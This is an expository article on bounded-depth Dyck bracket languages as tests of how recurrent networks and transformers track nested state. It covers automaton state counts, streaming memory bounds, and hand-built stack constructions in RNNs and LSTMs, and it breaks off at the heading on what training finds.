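# Bounded-depth Dyck languages as tests of nested-state tracking in neural sequence models

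## What are Dyck languages, and how do they test nested state?

A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of all correctly nested strings of given types of brackets. Arithmetic expressions and program code have the same nested structure, and sentences with clauses inside clauses have a looser form of it. Researchers use Dyck languages to test neural sequence models because a network needs some record of which brackets are still open, and in what order, to continue a half-finished string correctly. This record is called the nested state.

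The string `( [ ] { ( ) } )` has three types of bracket, and a program can check that they match by using a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first removed. The program reads the string from left to right and puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top bracket if the two match and otherwise rejects the string. The string is correct if the stack is empty at the end.

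| Step | Symbol | Stack afterwards (top at the right) | Depth | Only closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 4 | `{` | `( {` | 2 | `}` |
| 5 | `(` | `( { (` | 3 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | `( {` | 2 | `}` |
| 7 | `}` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 8 | `)` | empty | 0 | none; the string may end |

Steps 3 and 6 are easy because the partner is the symbol just before. Steps 7 and 8 are a harder test because the symbol before each is another closing bracket, and the partner lies further back, with other brackets opened and closed in between. Counting does not help much either. The string `( [ ) ]` has as many closing brackets as opening ones, but it is invalid at the third symbol because `)` does not match the `[` on top of the stack.

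### Definitions

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. Dyck-k is the language of all correctly nested strings built from k types of bracket, so its alphabet has 2k symbols. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, give its grammar as one rule with two options. A placeholder X becomes either nothing, or an opening bracket, another X, the matching closing bracket, and a further X. For the traced string, X first becomes `( X ) X`. The X after `)` then becomes nothing, the X inside the parentheses becomes `[ X ] X`, and the X after `]` becomes `{ ( ) }` over several steps.

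The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets, and the depth of the whole string is its maximum depth at any point. Hewitt and colleagues introduced Dyck-(k,m), the set of Dyck-k strings with depth at most m. Some later papers write D instead of m. The traced string has depth 3, so it belongs to Dyck-(3,3) but not to Dyck-(3,2).

Capping the depth makes a Dyck language regular, which means that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string once, can recognise it. For one bracket type and a cap of 2, the automaton needs a state for each of the depths 0, 1 and 2, plus one for strings that have already failed. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) writes the languages with caps 1 and 2 as the regular expressions `(ab)*` and `(a(ab)*b)*`, where `a` opens,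 `b` closes and the star means any number of repetitions. With three bracket types and a cap of 3, the states must distinguish 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible stacks of open brackets. Without a cap, there are infinitely many possible stacks, so no finite automaton can recognise the language.

To study how the demand for memory grows with nesting depth, a theory must include strings of any length. Every real model has a maximum input length, so its possible inputs form a finite set, which is always a regular language. But Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that fixing a maximum length removes the distinctions between many classes of language, and that the practical maximum keeps growing.

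A model can act as a recogniser or a generator of a Dyck language. A recogniser reads a whole string and decides whether it belongs to the language. A generator indicates after each prefix which symbols may come next. Language models are generators, but they output probabilities rather than lists of legal symbols, so the definition needs a threshold. Hewitt and colleagues define a model as generating a language if there is some ε > 0 such that the strings of the language are exactly those in which every symbol has probability at least ε, given the symbols before it. The threshold applies to each symbol because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. Strobl and colleagues note that one can convert any such generator into a recogniser.

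After `( [ ] {`, a generator for Dyck-(3,3) must give a probability of at least ε to each of the three opening brackets and to `}`, and less than ε to `)`, `]` and the end of the string. If the next symbol is `(`, the depth reaches 3 and the cap rules out every opening bracket, so only `)` is legal. In Dyck-3, which has no cap, all three opening brackets would still be legal. A perfect generator for a capped language must therefore also rule out brackets that exceed the cap. This makes testing beyond the cap a little awkward, because a model that gives low probability to an opening bracket at the maximum depth is correct. To test deeper nesting, a tester has to supply the extra opening brackets and score only how the model closes them.

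### Length, depth, distance and bracket types

Tests of nesting can get harder in four ways, which are easy to run together. Length is the number of symbols. Maximum depth is the most brackets open at once. Distance is the number of symbols between a bracket and its partner. The last is the number of bracket types. These four strings all have length 12:

| String | Maximum depth | Longest distance | Types |
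|---|---|---|---|
| `()()()()()()` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `([][][][][])` | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| `(((((())))))` | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| `([{([{}])}])` | 6 | 10 | 3 |

The second string has the same longest distance as the last two but only a third of their depth. Putting a thousand `[]` pairs inside its outer brackets instead of five raises its length to 2,002 and its longest distance to 2,000, but its depth stays at 2. It is then much longer than the string in the last row but still shallower. Reaching depth m takes at least 2m symbols, but a longer string isn't necessarily deeper.

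The third and fourth strings differ only in bracket types. Stacks of identical brackets differ only in height, so a counter is enough for the third string. With three bracket types, a stack of depth 6 can take 3⁶ = 729 forms, and the model has to tell them apart.

Experimenters vary length and depth separately. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes each string by its number of bracket pairs and, as a separate parameter, its depth. The distinction matters most when a test goes beyond the training data. Length generalisation is correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training, and depth generalisation is the same for deeper nesting. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains models on 10,000 strings of Dyck-(30,5) with at most 40 symbols, then tests them on strings of up to 2,560 symbols from the same language.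 The maximum length grows 64-fold while the depth limit stays at 5, so a good score is evidence of length generalisation but doesn't show whether the models can handle deeper nesting.

Distance needs care for a different reason: most pairs in a random string are close together, so a plain average mostly measures the easy ones. Hewitt and colleagues compute the probability of the correct closing bracket at each distance and then average over distances. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports accuracy on pairs at least 10 positions apart, where small transformers trained on Dyck-(20,10) score between 98.2% and 100% on new strings of the same kind. (Confusingly, the same paper uses "distance" alone for the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nesting, which is another thing again.)

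Two datasets with the same number of bracket types and the same depth cap m can also differ a great deal in how much deep nesting they contain, depending on how the strings are sampled. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* that a sampler which gives every legal symbol the same probability spends most of its time at depths m−1 and m, and seldom ends a string. On the language they use, Dyck-(8,10), with eight bracket types and a cap of 10, such a sampler would choose among eight opening brackets and one closing bracket at most depths, and so go deeper eight times out of nine. They instead follow Hewitt and colleagues and make opening and closing a bracket equally likely.

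### Why brackets became the standard test

The theoretical reason is a theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, from *The Algebraic Theory of Context-Free Languages* (1963), which many papers date to 1959. A language is context-free if it has a grammar in which each rule replaces a single placeholder, regardless of what surrounds it. Most of the nested structure in programming languages is context-free. According to the theorem, one can obtain every context-free language from a Dyck language by discarding the strings that fail some test a finite automaton can perform, then replacing each bracket symbol in the remaining strings with a fixed piece of text, possibly empty. Roos (2025) gives a machine-checked proof in *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem*.

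Palindromes of even length over a and b, for example, can be built from Dyck-2. An automaton first selects the strings in which all the opening brackets come before all the closing ones. Replacing both `(` and `)` with a, and both `[` and `]` with b, then yields every such palindrome. The string `( [ ] )`, for instance, becomes abba. The two halves match because the original brackets match, and the automaton and the replacement are only simple steps.

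Michael Hahn, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), cites this theorem as the reason researchers began testing how well recurrent networks model Dyck languages. The theorem does not carry over to the capped versions, because Dyck-(k,m) is regular, and filtering a regular language with an automaton and replacing symbols can only produce another regular language. Dyck-(k,m) therefore needs its own justification, and Hewitt and colleagues offer one from linguistics.

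In centre-embedding, a clause sits inside another clause, with words of the outer clause on both sides. The usual example is "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", which is grammatical but nearly unreadable. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine cases of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages and found none built like the rat sentence. The maximum depth in writing was three levels, and multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech.

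In *Depth-bounding is effective*, Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018) had a program learn grammars from unannotated newspaper sentences of up to 20 words, with no limit on depth. A 20-word sentence could in principle reach depth 10, but over 20 runs the learned analyses settled mostly at depth 2. This suggests that the depth limit comes from the sentences themselves rather than from the habits of the people who annotate them.

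Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues (2010), in *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints*, counted how many unfinished phrases a parser must hold in memory for each sentence of two annotated collections. With punctuation removed, three were enough for 99.53% of 92,328 sentences of telephone speech and for 97.66% of 39,883 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and no sentence needed more than five. About 2.3% of the *Journal* sentences need depth 4 when punctuation is removed. Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG*, quote 6.26%, which matches the count with punctuation left in.

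The evidence for a low limit is good, but the studies that arrive at three count different things. Karlsson counts clauses, while the parsing studies count unfinished phrases, in a type of parser that needs hardly any extra memory for clauses that pile up at the end of a sentence. Such clauses can nest more deeply. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010), writers and speakers avoid them only beyond three levels in simple varieties of language and beyond five in complex ones. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, also allow that discourse and narrative can nest more deeply than single sentences do. Experimenters also go beyond three; Zsámboki and colleagues, for example, cite Karlsson for m = 3 and then train on m = 10. The linguistic argument gives a reason to study a capped language, but it does not settle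 where the cap should be for a model that reads something other than ordinary sentences.

### How the two main architectures read a string

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers whose length is fixed in advance, however long the input. In the simplest version, the new state is h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b), where x_t encodes the current symbol, W, U and b are learned weights, and σ squashes each number into a fixed range. The network predicts the next symbol from the state alone, so after the first five symbols of the traced string, the state must hold everything the network retains about the open brackets `( { (`. A common variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds learned gates that control which parts of the state the network keeps, overwrites or outputs.

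A transformer has no such running summary. It turns each symbol into a vector that also encodes the symbol's position, and passes all the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at the others, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average. A small feed-forward network then processes the result. In a transformer that generates text, a mask restricts attention to the current and earlier positions. To predict the `}` at step 7 of the trace, the model can draw directly on the `{` at step 4, but its layers have to single out that bracket rather than the more recent `(` at step 5, which has already closed. The number of vectors grows with the length of the string, while the number of layers stays fixed.

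For either architecture, expressivity (what some setting of the weights could compute) and learnability (what training on finite data finds) need separate evidence. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. Their explanation is that theorists usually argue that a task is easy by constructing a solution by hand, and training may not find that solution.

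Bounded-depth tests therefore raise two questions: whether a model with a high score on Dyck-(k,m) tracks the open brackets or follows a simpler rule that gives the same answers on the test strings, and what the score implies about nesting deeper than m. Suppose one machine has an unlimited stack and another has exactly m slots. Both close every bracket correctly in every string of Dyck-(k,m), however long. They differ only on strings nested deeper than m, so no test limited to depth m can distinguish them. A certificate (a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that a model behaves correctly on untested inputs) would have to draw on something besides the score.

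## Why does unlimited nesting need unlimited memory?

A finite automaton's only record of what it has read is its current state. If two prefixes lead to the same state, then whatever ending is added to both, the automaton accepts both strings or rejects both. To prove that no finite automaton recognises Dyck-k, it is therefore enough to find infinitely many prefixes that must all lead to different states in a correct recogniser.

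Unlimited nesting requires unlimited memory even with one bracket type. Suppose an automaton with 100 states recognises Dyck-1 and reads each of the 101 prefixes made of 0 to 100 opening brackets. There are more prefixes than states, so at least two prefixes must lead to the same state, say the ones with 37 and 62 brackets. Adding 37 closing brackets to the first gives a correct string, but adding them to the second leaves 25 brackets open. The automaton either accepts both strings or rejects both, so it misclassifies one of them. The same argument applies to any finite number of states, because there are always enough prefixes to outnumber them.

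With several bracket types, the order of the open brackets matters as well as their number. The ending `] )` completes the prefix `( [`, but after `[ (` it fails at its first symbol. In general, writing the matching closing bracket for each entry in a stack, from the top down, gives an ending that completes exactly the prefixes that leave that stack. Different stacks therefore need different states. Two prefixes with the same stack, such as `( [` and `( { } [`, allow the same endings, so they can share a state. As long as the string has been correct so far, a recogniser therefore needs to remember only the stack.

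This is a case of the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which concerns the set of endings that complete each prefix. By the theorem, the smallest automaton for a language has one state for each distinct set, and a language with infinitely many distinct sets has no finite automaton. Brzozowski and Liu (2010), in *Quotient Complexity of Star-Free Languages*, call these sets left quotients and measure a regular language's complexity by how many it has.

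The argument also applies to generators. If two prefixes leave a generator with the same memory contents, it makes the same predictions for all later symbols, so it allows the ending `] )` after both prefixes or after neither.

### Counting the states under a cap

A cap of m leaves one empty stack, k stacks with one bracket, k² with two, and so on up to k^m. The total is

1 + k + k² + … + k^m = (k^(m+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

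for two or more bracket types, and m + 1 for one type. To build the automaton, give each stack its own state. An opening bracket leads to the state with that bracket on top, a matching closing bracket leads back, and everything else, including an opening bracket when m are already open, leads to one extra state for failed strings. The automaton starts at the empty stack and accepts a string if it ends there. This recognises Dyck-(k,m), so the language is regular. No smaller automaton will do, because closing the open brackets never takes a string above the cap, and so the endings that separate one stack from another are still available.

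| Types k | Cap m | Possible stacks | Bits to number the states | m log₂ k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | 11 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 585 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 1,227,133,513 | 31 | 30 |
| 8 | 20 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 60 |

The last two columns stay close together because most stacks are full ones. With at least two bracket types, all the shorter stacks together number fewer than the k^m stacks of depth m, so counting them adds at most one bit. Roughly m log₂ k bits are therefore both necessary and sufficient. (Hewitt and colleagues give the number of states as k^(m+1) − 1, which is exact for two types and too high by a factor of k − 1 for more. The difference doesn't affect their results, among them a lower bound on the hidden units a recurrent network needs.)

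The number of states grows exponentially with the depth cap, but the memory needed to store the state grows only linearly. With eight bracket types, raising the cap from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of states by about a billion but adds only 30 bits of memory. A machine that stores the stack itself needs three more bits for each extra level, while a table of the whole automaton needs eight times as many new entries at each level as at the one before.

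### An infinite ladder of regular languages

For a fixed k, every string in Dyck-(k,1) is also in Dyck-(k,2), every string in Dyck-(k,2) is in Dyck-(k,3), and so on. Each increase in the depth cap adds the strings that reach the new depth. Every correctly nested string has a finite depth, so it belongs to at least one of these capped languages, and their union is Dyck-k. Each capped language is regular, meaning that some finite automaton recognizes it, but no single finite automaton handles every depth, so Dyck-k is not regular.

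For one bracket type, each increase in the depth cap also makes the language harder to describe, in a sense that automata theorists have made exact. Altabaa and colleagues note that all the capped languages are star-free. A star-free language can be built from single symbols by union, complement (taking all the strings outside a language) and concatenation (joining strings end to end), without the star for unlimited repetition. The language `(ab)*` is star-free even though it is usually written with a star, because apart from the empty string it contains exactly the strings that begin with a, end with b and have neither aa nor bb inside.

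The dot-depth of a star-free language is roughly the number of layers of concatenation (written as a dot) needed to describe it, with complements and unions allowed between layers. Knast and Brzozowski (1978) proved in *The dot-depth hierarchy of star-free languages is infinite* that there are infinitely many distinct levels. The capped languages are direct examples, since Pin (2016) states in *The dot-depth hierarchy, 45 years later* that the one-type language with cap m is at level m but not at level m − 1.

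Thomas (1984), in *An application of the Ehrenfeucht-Fraisse game in formal language theory*, gave a second proof using a close variant, the strings that reach depth m exactly. He used an equivalent definition of the levels, based on how often a logical description must switch between "there are positions such that" and "for all positions". Two players compare a correct string with an incorrect one. In each round, the first player marks some positions in either string, and the second tries to mark positions in the other that carry the same symbols in the same order. If the second player can always succeed, no description limited to the corresponding numbers of switches and positions can tell the strings apart.

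For depth 1, Thomas compares a long run of `()` pairs with two such runs separated by a single unmatched `(`. The second player can match any short sequence of brackets that the first player marks in either string with the same sequence in the other, so one round never exposes the extra bracket. He then nests this construction to get a pair of strings for each greater depth, and the second player can survive one more round with each added level.

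Dot-depth measures how complicated a description has to be, not how much memory is needed. With one bracket type, moving up one level of dot-depth adds only one state to the automaton. Dot-depth is still relevant to neural networks because some theories model a transformer as a logical formula. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* studies a logic that can refer to the previous symbol and to whether something occurred earlier, and shows that it can define the one-type language with cap 1 but not the one with cap 2. In a long run of `()` pairs, the nearby symbols are the same whether or not the run is inside an open bracket. Knowing that `((` and `))` have both occurred doesn't help unless one also knows which came last.

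### How fast the memory must grow

Unlimited nesting needs unlimited memory in the sense that no fixed amount of working memory is enough for every string in Dyck-k. Working memory is the number of bits the machine can write and change, not counting the input string, which it can only read. The claim holds even if the machine can reread the string, because Dyck-k is not regular and, as *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants* (2015) notes, a machine with constant working space accepts only regular languages.

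How fast the required memory grows depends on the number of bracket types and on how the machine is allowed to read the string. In the table, n is the length of the string, and the last three rows leave out constant factors.

| Language | How the machine reads | Working bits | For n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(8,10) | once | 31 | 31 |
| Dyck-1 | once | log₂ n | 20 |
| Dyck-2 | once, deterministic | n/2 | 500,000 |
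| Dyck-2 | once, with random choices | √(n log₂ n) | 4,500 |
| Dyck-2 | forwards then backwards, with random choices | (log₂ n)² | 400 |
| Dyck-2 | as often as it likes | log₂ n | 20 |

Dyck-1 needs only a counter, which takes about log₂ n bits for a string of length n. A Dyck-2 string of the same length can begin with n/2 opening brackets, so there are 2^(n/2) possible stacks halfway through. A deterministic machine that reads the string once needs a different memory state for each stack, which takes n/2 bits. For strings with k bracket types that reach depth d, the same count gives d log₂ k bits. The memory needed is therefore proportional to depth, and it grows in proportion to length only because longer strings can be deeper.

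This can also be seen as a communication problem. Suppose one person holds the opening half of the string, another holds the closing half, and they want to know whether the halves match. The first person could run the machine on the opening half and send its memory contents to the second, who finishes the run. The memory must therefore be large enough to hold everything the second person needs to know about the opening half. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to recurrent networks, where the message is the hidden state.

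Using more than two bracket types changes little. Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak (2014), in *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, replace each bracket with a short code made of two types. With eight types, each code has three brackets, one for each binary digit of the type's number. Type 6, which is 110 in binary, opens as `[ [ (` and closes as `) ] ]`. The new string is three times as deep as the old one and is correctly nested exactly when the old one is.

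Their main result concerns machines that may make random choices. Such a machine can check Dyck-2 in one reading with about √(n log n) bits. It always accepts a correct string, and it accepts an incorrect one only with a very small probability. Instead of the brackets on the stack, it keeps short numerical summaries of them. An earlier version of the work, Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak (2009), explains the method for the case in which all the opening brackets come first:

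1. The machine picks a large prime p and a random number α below p, and cuts the opening half into blocks of √n brackets, with one running sum for each block.
2. Each `(` at depth h adds α^h to its block's sum, modulo p. Each `[` adds nothing.
3. In the closing half, each `)` subtracts α^h from the sum of the block that contains its partner, where h is the partner's depth. Each `]` subtracts nothing.
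4. The machine accepts if every sum has returned to zero.

The additions and subtractions cancel if all the brackets match, but a mismatched pair leaves at least one sum that is a nonzero polynomial in α. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most n has at most n roots modulo p, so the probability that a random α hides the error is at most n/p. For a string of a million brackets and a prime of about n², the machine keeps 500 sums of about 40 bits each, or about 20,000 bits instead of 500,000. The chance of missing an error is at most one in a million.

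Randomness doesn't reduce the requirement much further. Magniez and colleagues prove this with strings whose nesting depth rises in stages. Each stage opens a long run of brackets, closes some of them down to an unpredictable depth, closes and reopens one bracket there, and then opens more brackets before the next stage. The bracket at the turning point may be of the wrong type. The machine can catch this immediately only if it has stored the long run. It can also catch the error when the whole string closes at the end, but only if it has stored the position of every turning point. They show that a one-pass machine with a sufficiently low error rate needs at least on the order of √(n log n) bits, which matches the memory their method uses.

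Several readings in the same direction help only a little. Jain and Nayak (2010), in *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, proved that a randomised machine with T forward readings still needs on the order of √n/T bits. Adding a single reading from right to left helps far more, and Magniez and colleagues use one to reduce the memory to about (log n)² bits. Their machine merges its summaries more aggressively, so it misses some mismatched pairs on the way forward, but it checks those pairs on the way back.

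The order within each pair greatly affects how much memory is needed. If `)(` cancelled as well as `()`, and likewise for square brackets, a randomised machine could check the string in one pass with memory that grows only as a power of log n. In *New Streaming Algorithms for Old Problems*, Lipton (2009), who had proved the underlying result with Zeke Zalcstein decades before, asks why the ordinary Dyck language is so much harder.

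A deterministic machine that can reread a string of length n any number of times needs only about log n bits of working memory. On each pass, it checks one depth by counting the current depth, storing the latest opening bracket at the depth being checked, and comparing that bracket with the one that closes it. For the string `( [ ] { ( ) } )`, the first pass checks the outer parentheses, the second checks `[ ]` and `{ }`, and the third checks the inner parentheses. The machine stores only one bracket and a few numbers no larger than n, however deep the string is, but a string with n/2 levels takes n/2 passes. Hotz and Messerschmidt stated the log n result in the title of a 1975 technical report, which appears among the references of *Characterizations of the Dyck sets*.

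This machine still needs the information a stack would hold, but gets that information from the input, which stays available and doesn't count as working memory. The one-pass bound therefore applies directly to a recurrent network, but not in the same way to a transformer, which can look back at every earlier symbol.

### Every real machine is finite

The theorem might seem irrelevant in practice because it rules out something nobody could build or use. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion bits, so it has a finite number of states and is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. The same is true of every other computer, so none can recognise Dyck-k, and no user will ever type in an infinitely deep string.

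One reply is that the proof also applies to finite machines. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b memory states. If it reads its input once and makes no random choices, it cannot distinguish all possible stacks of k bracket types beyond a depth of b / log₂ k. This limit is 128 billion levels for the laptop with two bracket types, which is too high to matter in practice, but only 10 levels for a machine with 31 bits and eight types. Bhattamishra and colleagues similarly argue for relating a network's size to the length of its input, rather than asking what a single network could do as inputs grow without limit.

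The other reply concerns the procedure rather than the hardware. The stack program and an automaton for Dyck-(8,10) written out as a table are both finite, and both classify every string up to depth 10 correctly. At depth 11, the stack program runs the same few lines of code as before. If it runs out of memory, it can report that, and someone can add more without changing the program. The table needs about 8.6 billion new entries, which its existing entries don't determine. The infinite language is a way to state this difference. With enough memory for each string, the stack program recognises Dyck-k, while the table recognises only Dyck-(8,10) however much memory is available.

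Hewitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They point out that human speakers also have finite memory, and that classing every finite-memory language as regular hides most of what one would want to know. They suggest studying how a network organises its memory, for example whether it works like a stack, as well as which class of languages it can recognise.

The objection has some force when a trained network fails. A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so beyond some depth it cannot track every stack of two or more bracket types. But that depth can be very large. A network with 1,000 hidden units of 16 bits each has 16,000 bits, enough in principle for more than 5,000 levels of eight bracket types. If such a network starts making mistakes at depth 12, a shortage of memory is not the cause.

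## How does a recurrent network store a stack of limited depth?

A recurrent network with d hidden units of p bits each has at most 2^(dp) states. It is therefore a finite automaton and can handle only regular languages, which include Dyck-(k,m) but not Dyck-k. Ten 16-bit units allow 2^160 states, far more than most bounded-depth languages need. It is harder to explain how a network with a few thousand weights, applied unchanged at every step, could use so many states.

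Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, but their proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, so that the digits of one number can hold a whole stack. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that this construction pushes a 0 by replacing the number g with g/4 + 1/4, and that about 15 pushes use up the precision of a 32-bit number. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that one simple type of recurrent network is exactly as powerful as a finite automaton if its precision is finite, and at least as powerful as an automaton with an unlimited stack if its precision is arbitrary.

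With p fixed, a deeper stack takes more units. The standard way to build an automaton into a network uses a separate unit for each pair of a state and a last symbol, and switches on one unit at a time. For Dyck-(k,m), this takes about k^(m+1) units. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, 100,000 bracket types, roughly the size of a vocabulary, and a depth of 3 would take 10^20 units. The method is wasteful because it treats each possible stack as separate, even though most stacks share most of their brackets with many others.

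### Two copies of the stack in a simple network

Hewitt and colleagues instead divide the state into m slots of k units. A slot that holds `[` has a 1 in the unit for `[` and 0 elsewhere, and an empty slot is all zeros. In their simple recurrent network, the top of the stack is always in slot 1. An opening bracket should shift every slot's contents down one place and go into slot 1, and a closing bracket should shift everything up one place.

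The obstacle is that the network moves its contents by multiplying the state by the matrix W, and W is the same for every symbol. It can't move things down for one symbol and up for another. The solution is to do both every time and delete the wrong result:

1. The state holds two copies of the stack, a push copy and a pop copy, and one of them is always all zeros. W adds the two together, then writes the sum into the push copy moved down and into the pop copy moved up.
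2. The input term adds a large negative number to every unit of the copy that doesn't fit the current symbol. If the symbol is an opening bracket, the input term also writes it into slot 1 of the push copy.
3. The squashing function σ turns large negative numbers into 0 and large positive ones into 1.

This takes 2mk units. With two bracket types and two slots, there are eight units, and the string `( [ ] )` gives these states:

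| Symbol | Push copy (slot 1, slot 2) | Pop copy (slot 1, slot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 10 00 | 00 00 |
| `[` | 01 10 | 00 00 |
| `]` | 00 00 | 10 00 |
| `)` | 00 00 | 00 00 |

The proof relies on σ reaching exactly 0 and 1. The mathematical function only approaches those values, but in finite precision it rounds to them once the input is large enough in magnitude. A bracket can therefore stay in the state for any number of steps without fading.

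### One copy in an LSTM

An LSTM has a cell state c_t and a hidden state h_t, which it updates as follows:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors unit by unit, and c̃_t is the candidate new content. The three gates take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t keeps or erases old content, the input gate i_t admits or blocks new content, and the output gate o_t controls which parts of the cell state appear in the hidden state.

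Gates can act on one slot and leave the others alone, so nothing has to move and one copy of the stack is enough. Hewitt and colleagues put the bottom of the stack in slot 1 and let it grow towards slot m. The cell state holds the whole stack, while the hidden state shows only the top bracket, in its own slot. All three gates take the hidden state as input, so the position of the top bracket determines where they act:

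- For an opening bracket, c̃_t offers the bracket to every slot, and the input gate opens only at the slot just after the top.
- For a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the top slot.
- In both cases, the output gate hides everything below the new top.

Each gate computes only a sum and a threshold. Up to a large scaling factor, the input to the forget gate at a given slot is 1.5, minus 1 if the slot holds the top of the stack and minus another 1 if the symbol is a closing bracket. The sum is negative only when both conditions hold, and the gate then erases the slot. The input gate works the same way with the signs reversed. The construction takes mk units. Because c̃_t depends only on the current symbol, the construction never uses the part of the LSTM that resembles a simple recurrent network.

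### What happens to a third bracket

The next table shows how a two-slot LSTM stack processes `( [ ] [ ( ) ] )`, using the gate equations from Hewitt and colleagues. The string reaches depth 3 at the fifth symbol.

| Step | Symbol | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Visible in the hidden state | Closing brackets allowed next | Correct closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | empty | `(` | `)` | `)` |
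| 2 | `[` | `(` | `[` | `[` | `]` | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | `(` | empty | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| 4 | `[` | `(` | `[` | `[` | `]` | `]` |
| 5 | `(` | `(` | `[` | nothing | none | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | `(` | `[` | `(` and `[` | `)` and `]` | `]` |
| 7 | `]` | empty | empty | nothing | none | `)` |
| 8 | `)` | empty | empty | nothing | none | none |

The new bracket at step 5 needs a third slot, but the network has only two, so no input gate opens and the cell state doesn't change. The output gate still hides the old top and everything below it, so the hidden state is all zeros, as it is for an empty stack. At step 6, the forget gate erases nothing because no top is visible, and the output gate opens for both slots, so both stored brackets appear in the hidden state. Both slots now count as the top, so the next closing bracket erases both stored brackets.

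None of this breaks the rules of Dyck-(2,2), because the network correctly gave the fifth symbol a low probability and a tester supplied it anyway.

The simple recurrent network fails differently on the same string. A third open bracket pushes the oldest one out of the last slot, so the network closes the two most recent brackets correctly and gets only the final closing bracket wrong. The two constructions give the same answers on strings within the depth limit.

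### Fewer units per bracket

With one unit per bracket type, each slot needs k units for k types. Binary codes need only ⌈log₂ k⌉ units per slot (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), but they can make the network confuse bracket types when it reads the top bracket. Its output layer scores each closing bracket by multiplying the slot's units by a row of weights and adding the results. If the rows are the codes themselves and the slot holds 011, then 011 and 111 both score 2, so the scores don't show which bracket is correct.

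Hewitt and colleagues solve this by storing each code followed by a copy with every bit flipped, so that 011 becomes 011100. The score then counts the bits on which the two codes agree. With three-bit codes, the matching row scores 3 and every other row at most 2. Another ⌈log k⌉ − 1 units hold a constant that lowers every score, leaving the matching row at 1 and the others at most 0. This takes 3⌈log k⌉ − 1 units per slot, or 3m⌈log k⌉ − m for the whole LSTM. The simple network again needs twice as many.

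| Construction | Hidden units | Dyck-(8,10) | 100,000 types, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per state and symbol | about k^(m+1) | 8.6 billion | 10^20 |
| Simple network, one unit per type | 2mk | 160 | 600,000 |
| LSTM, one unit per type | mk | 80 | 300,000 |
| LSTM, binary codes | 3m⌈log k⌉ − m | 80 | 150 |
| Lower bound with one-bit units | m log k | 30 | 50 |

For the vocabulary-sized example, the number of units falls from 10^20 to 150, well within the size of networks that people train. With eight types, the binary code doesn't reduce the number of units, because 3⌈log 8⌉ − 1 is also 8; it helps only with larger alphabets.

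The last row follows from the number of possible stacks. The network needs a different state for each of the k^m full stacks, so 2^(dp) ≥ k^m, or d ≥ m log k / p. The bound holds however complicated the update rule is. It therefore covers LSTMs, state-space models and linear transformers, which all fit Bhattamishra and colleagues' broad definition of a recurrent model as any function that updates a fixed number of bits.

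Hewitt and colleagues call their constructions optimal up to a constant factor, and that factor includes p. Their units take only two or three values, while a real unit might have 16 or 32 bits. With 16-bit units, the lower bound for the vocabulary example is only four units, though nobody has shown that four units could store the stack with an ordinary update rule.

### What training finds

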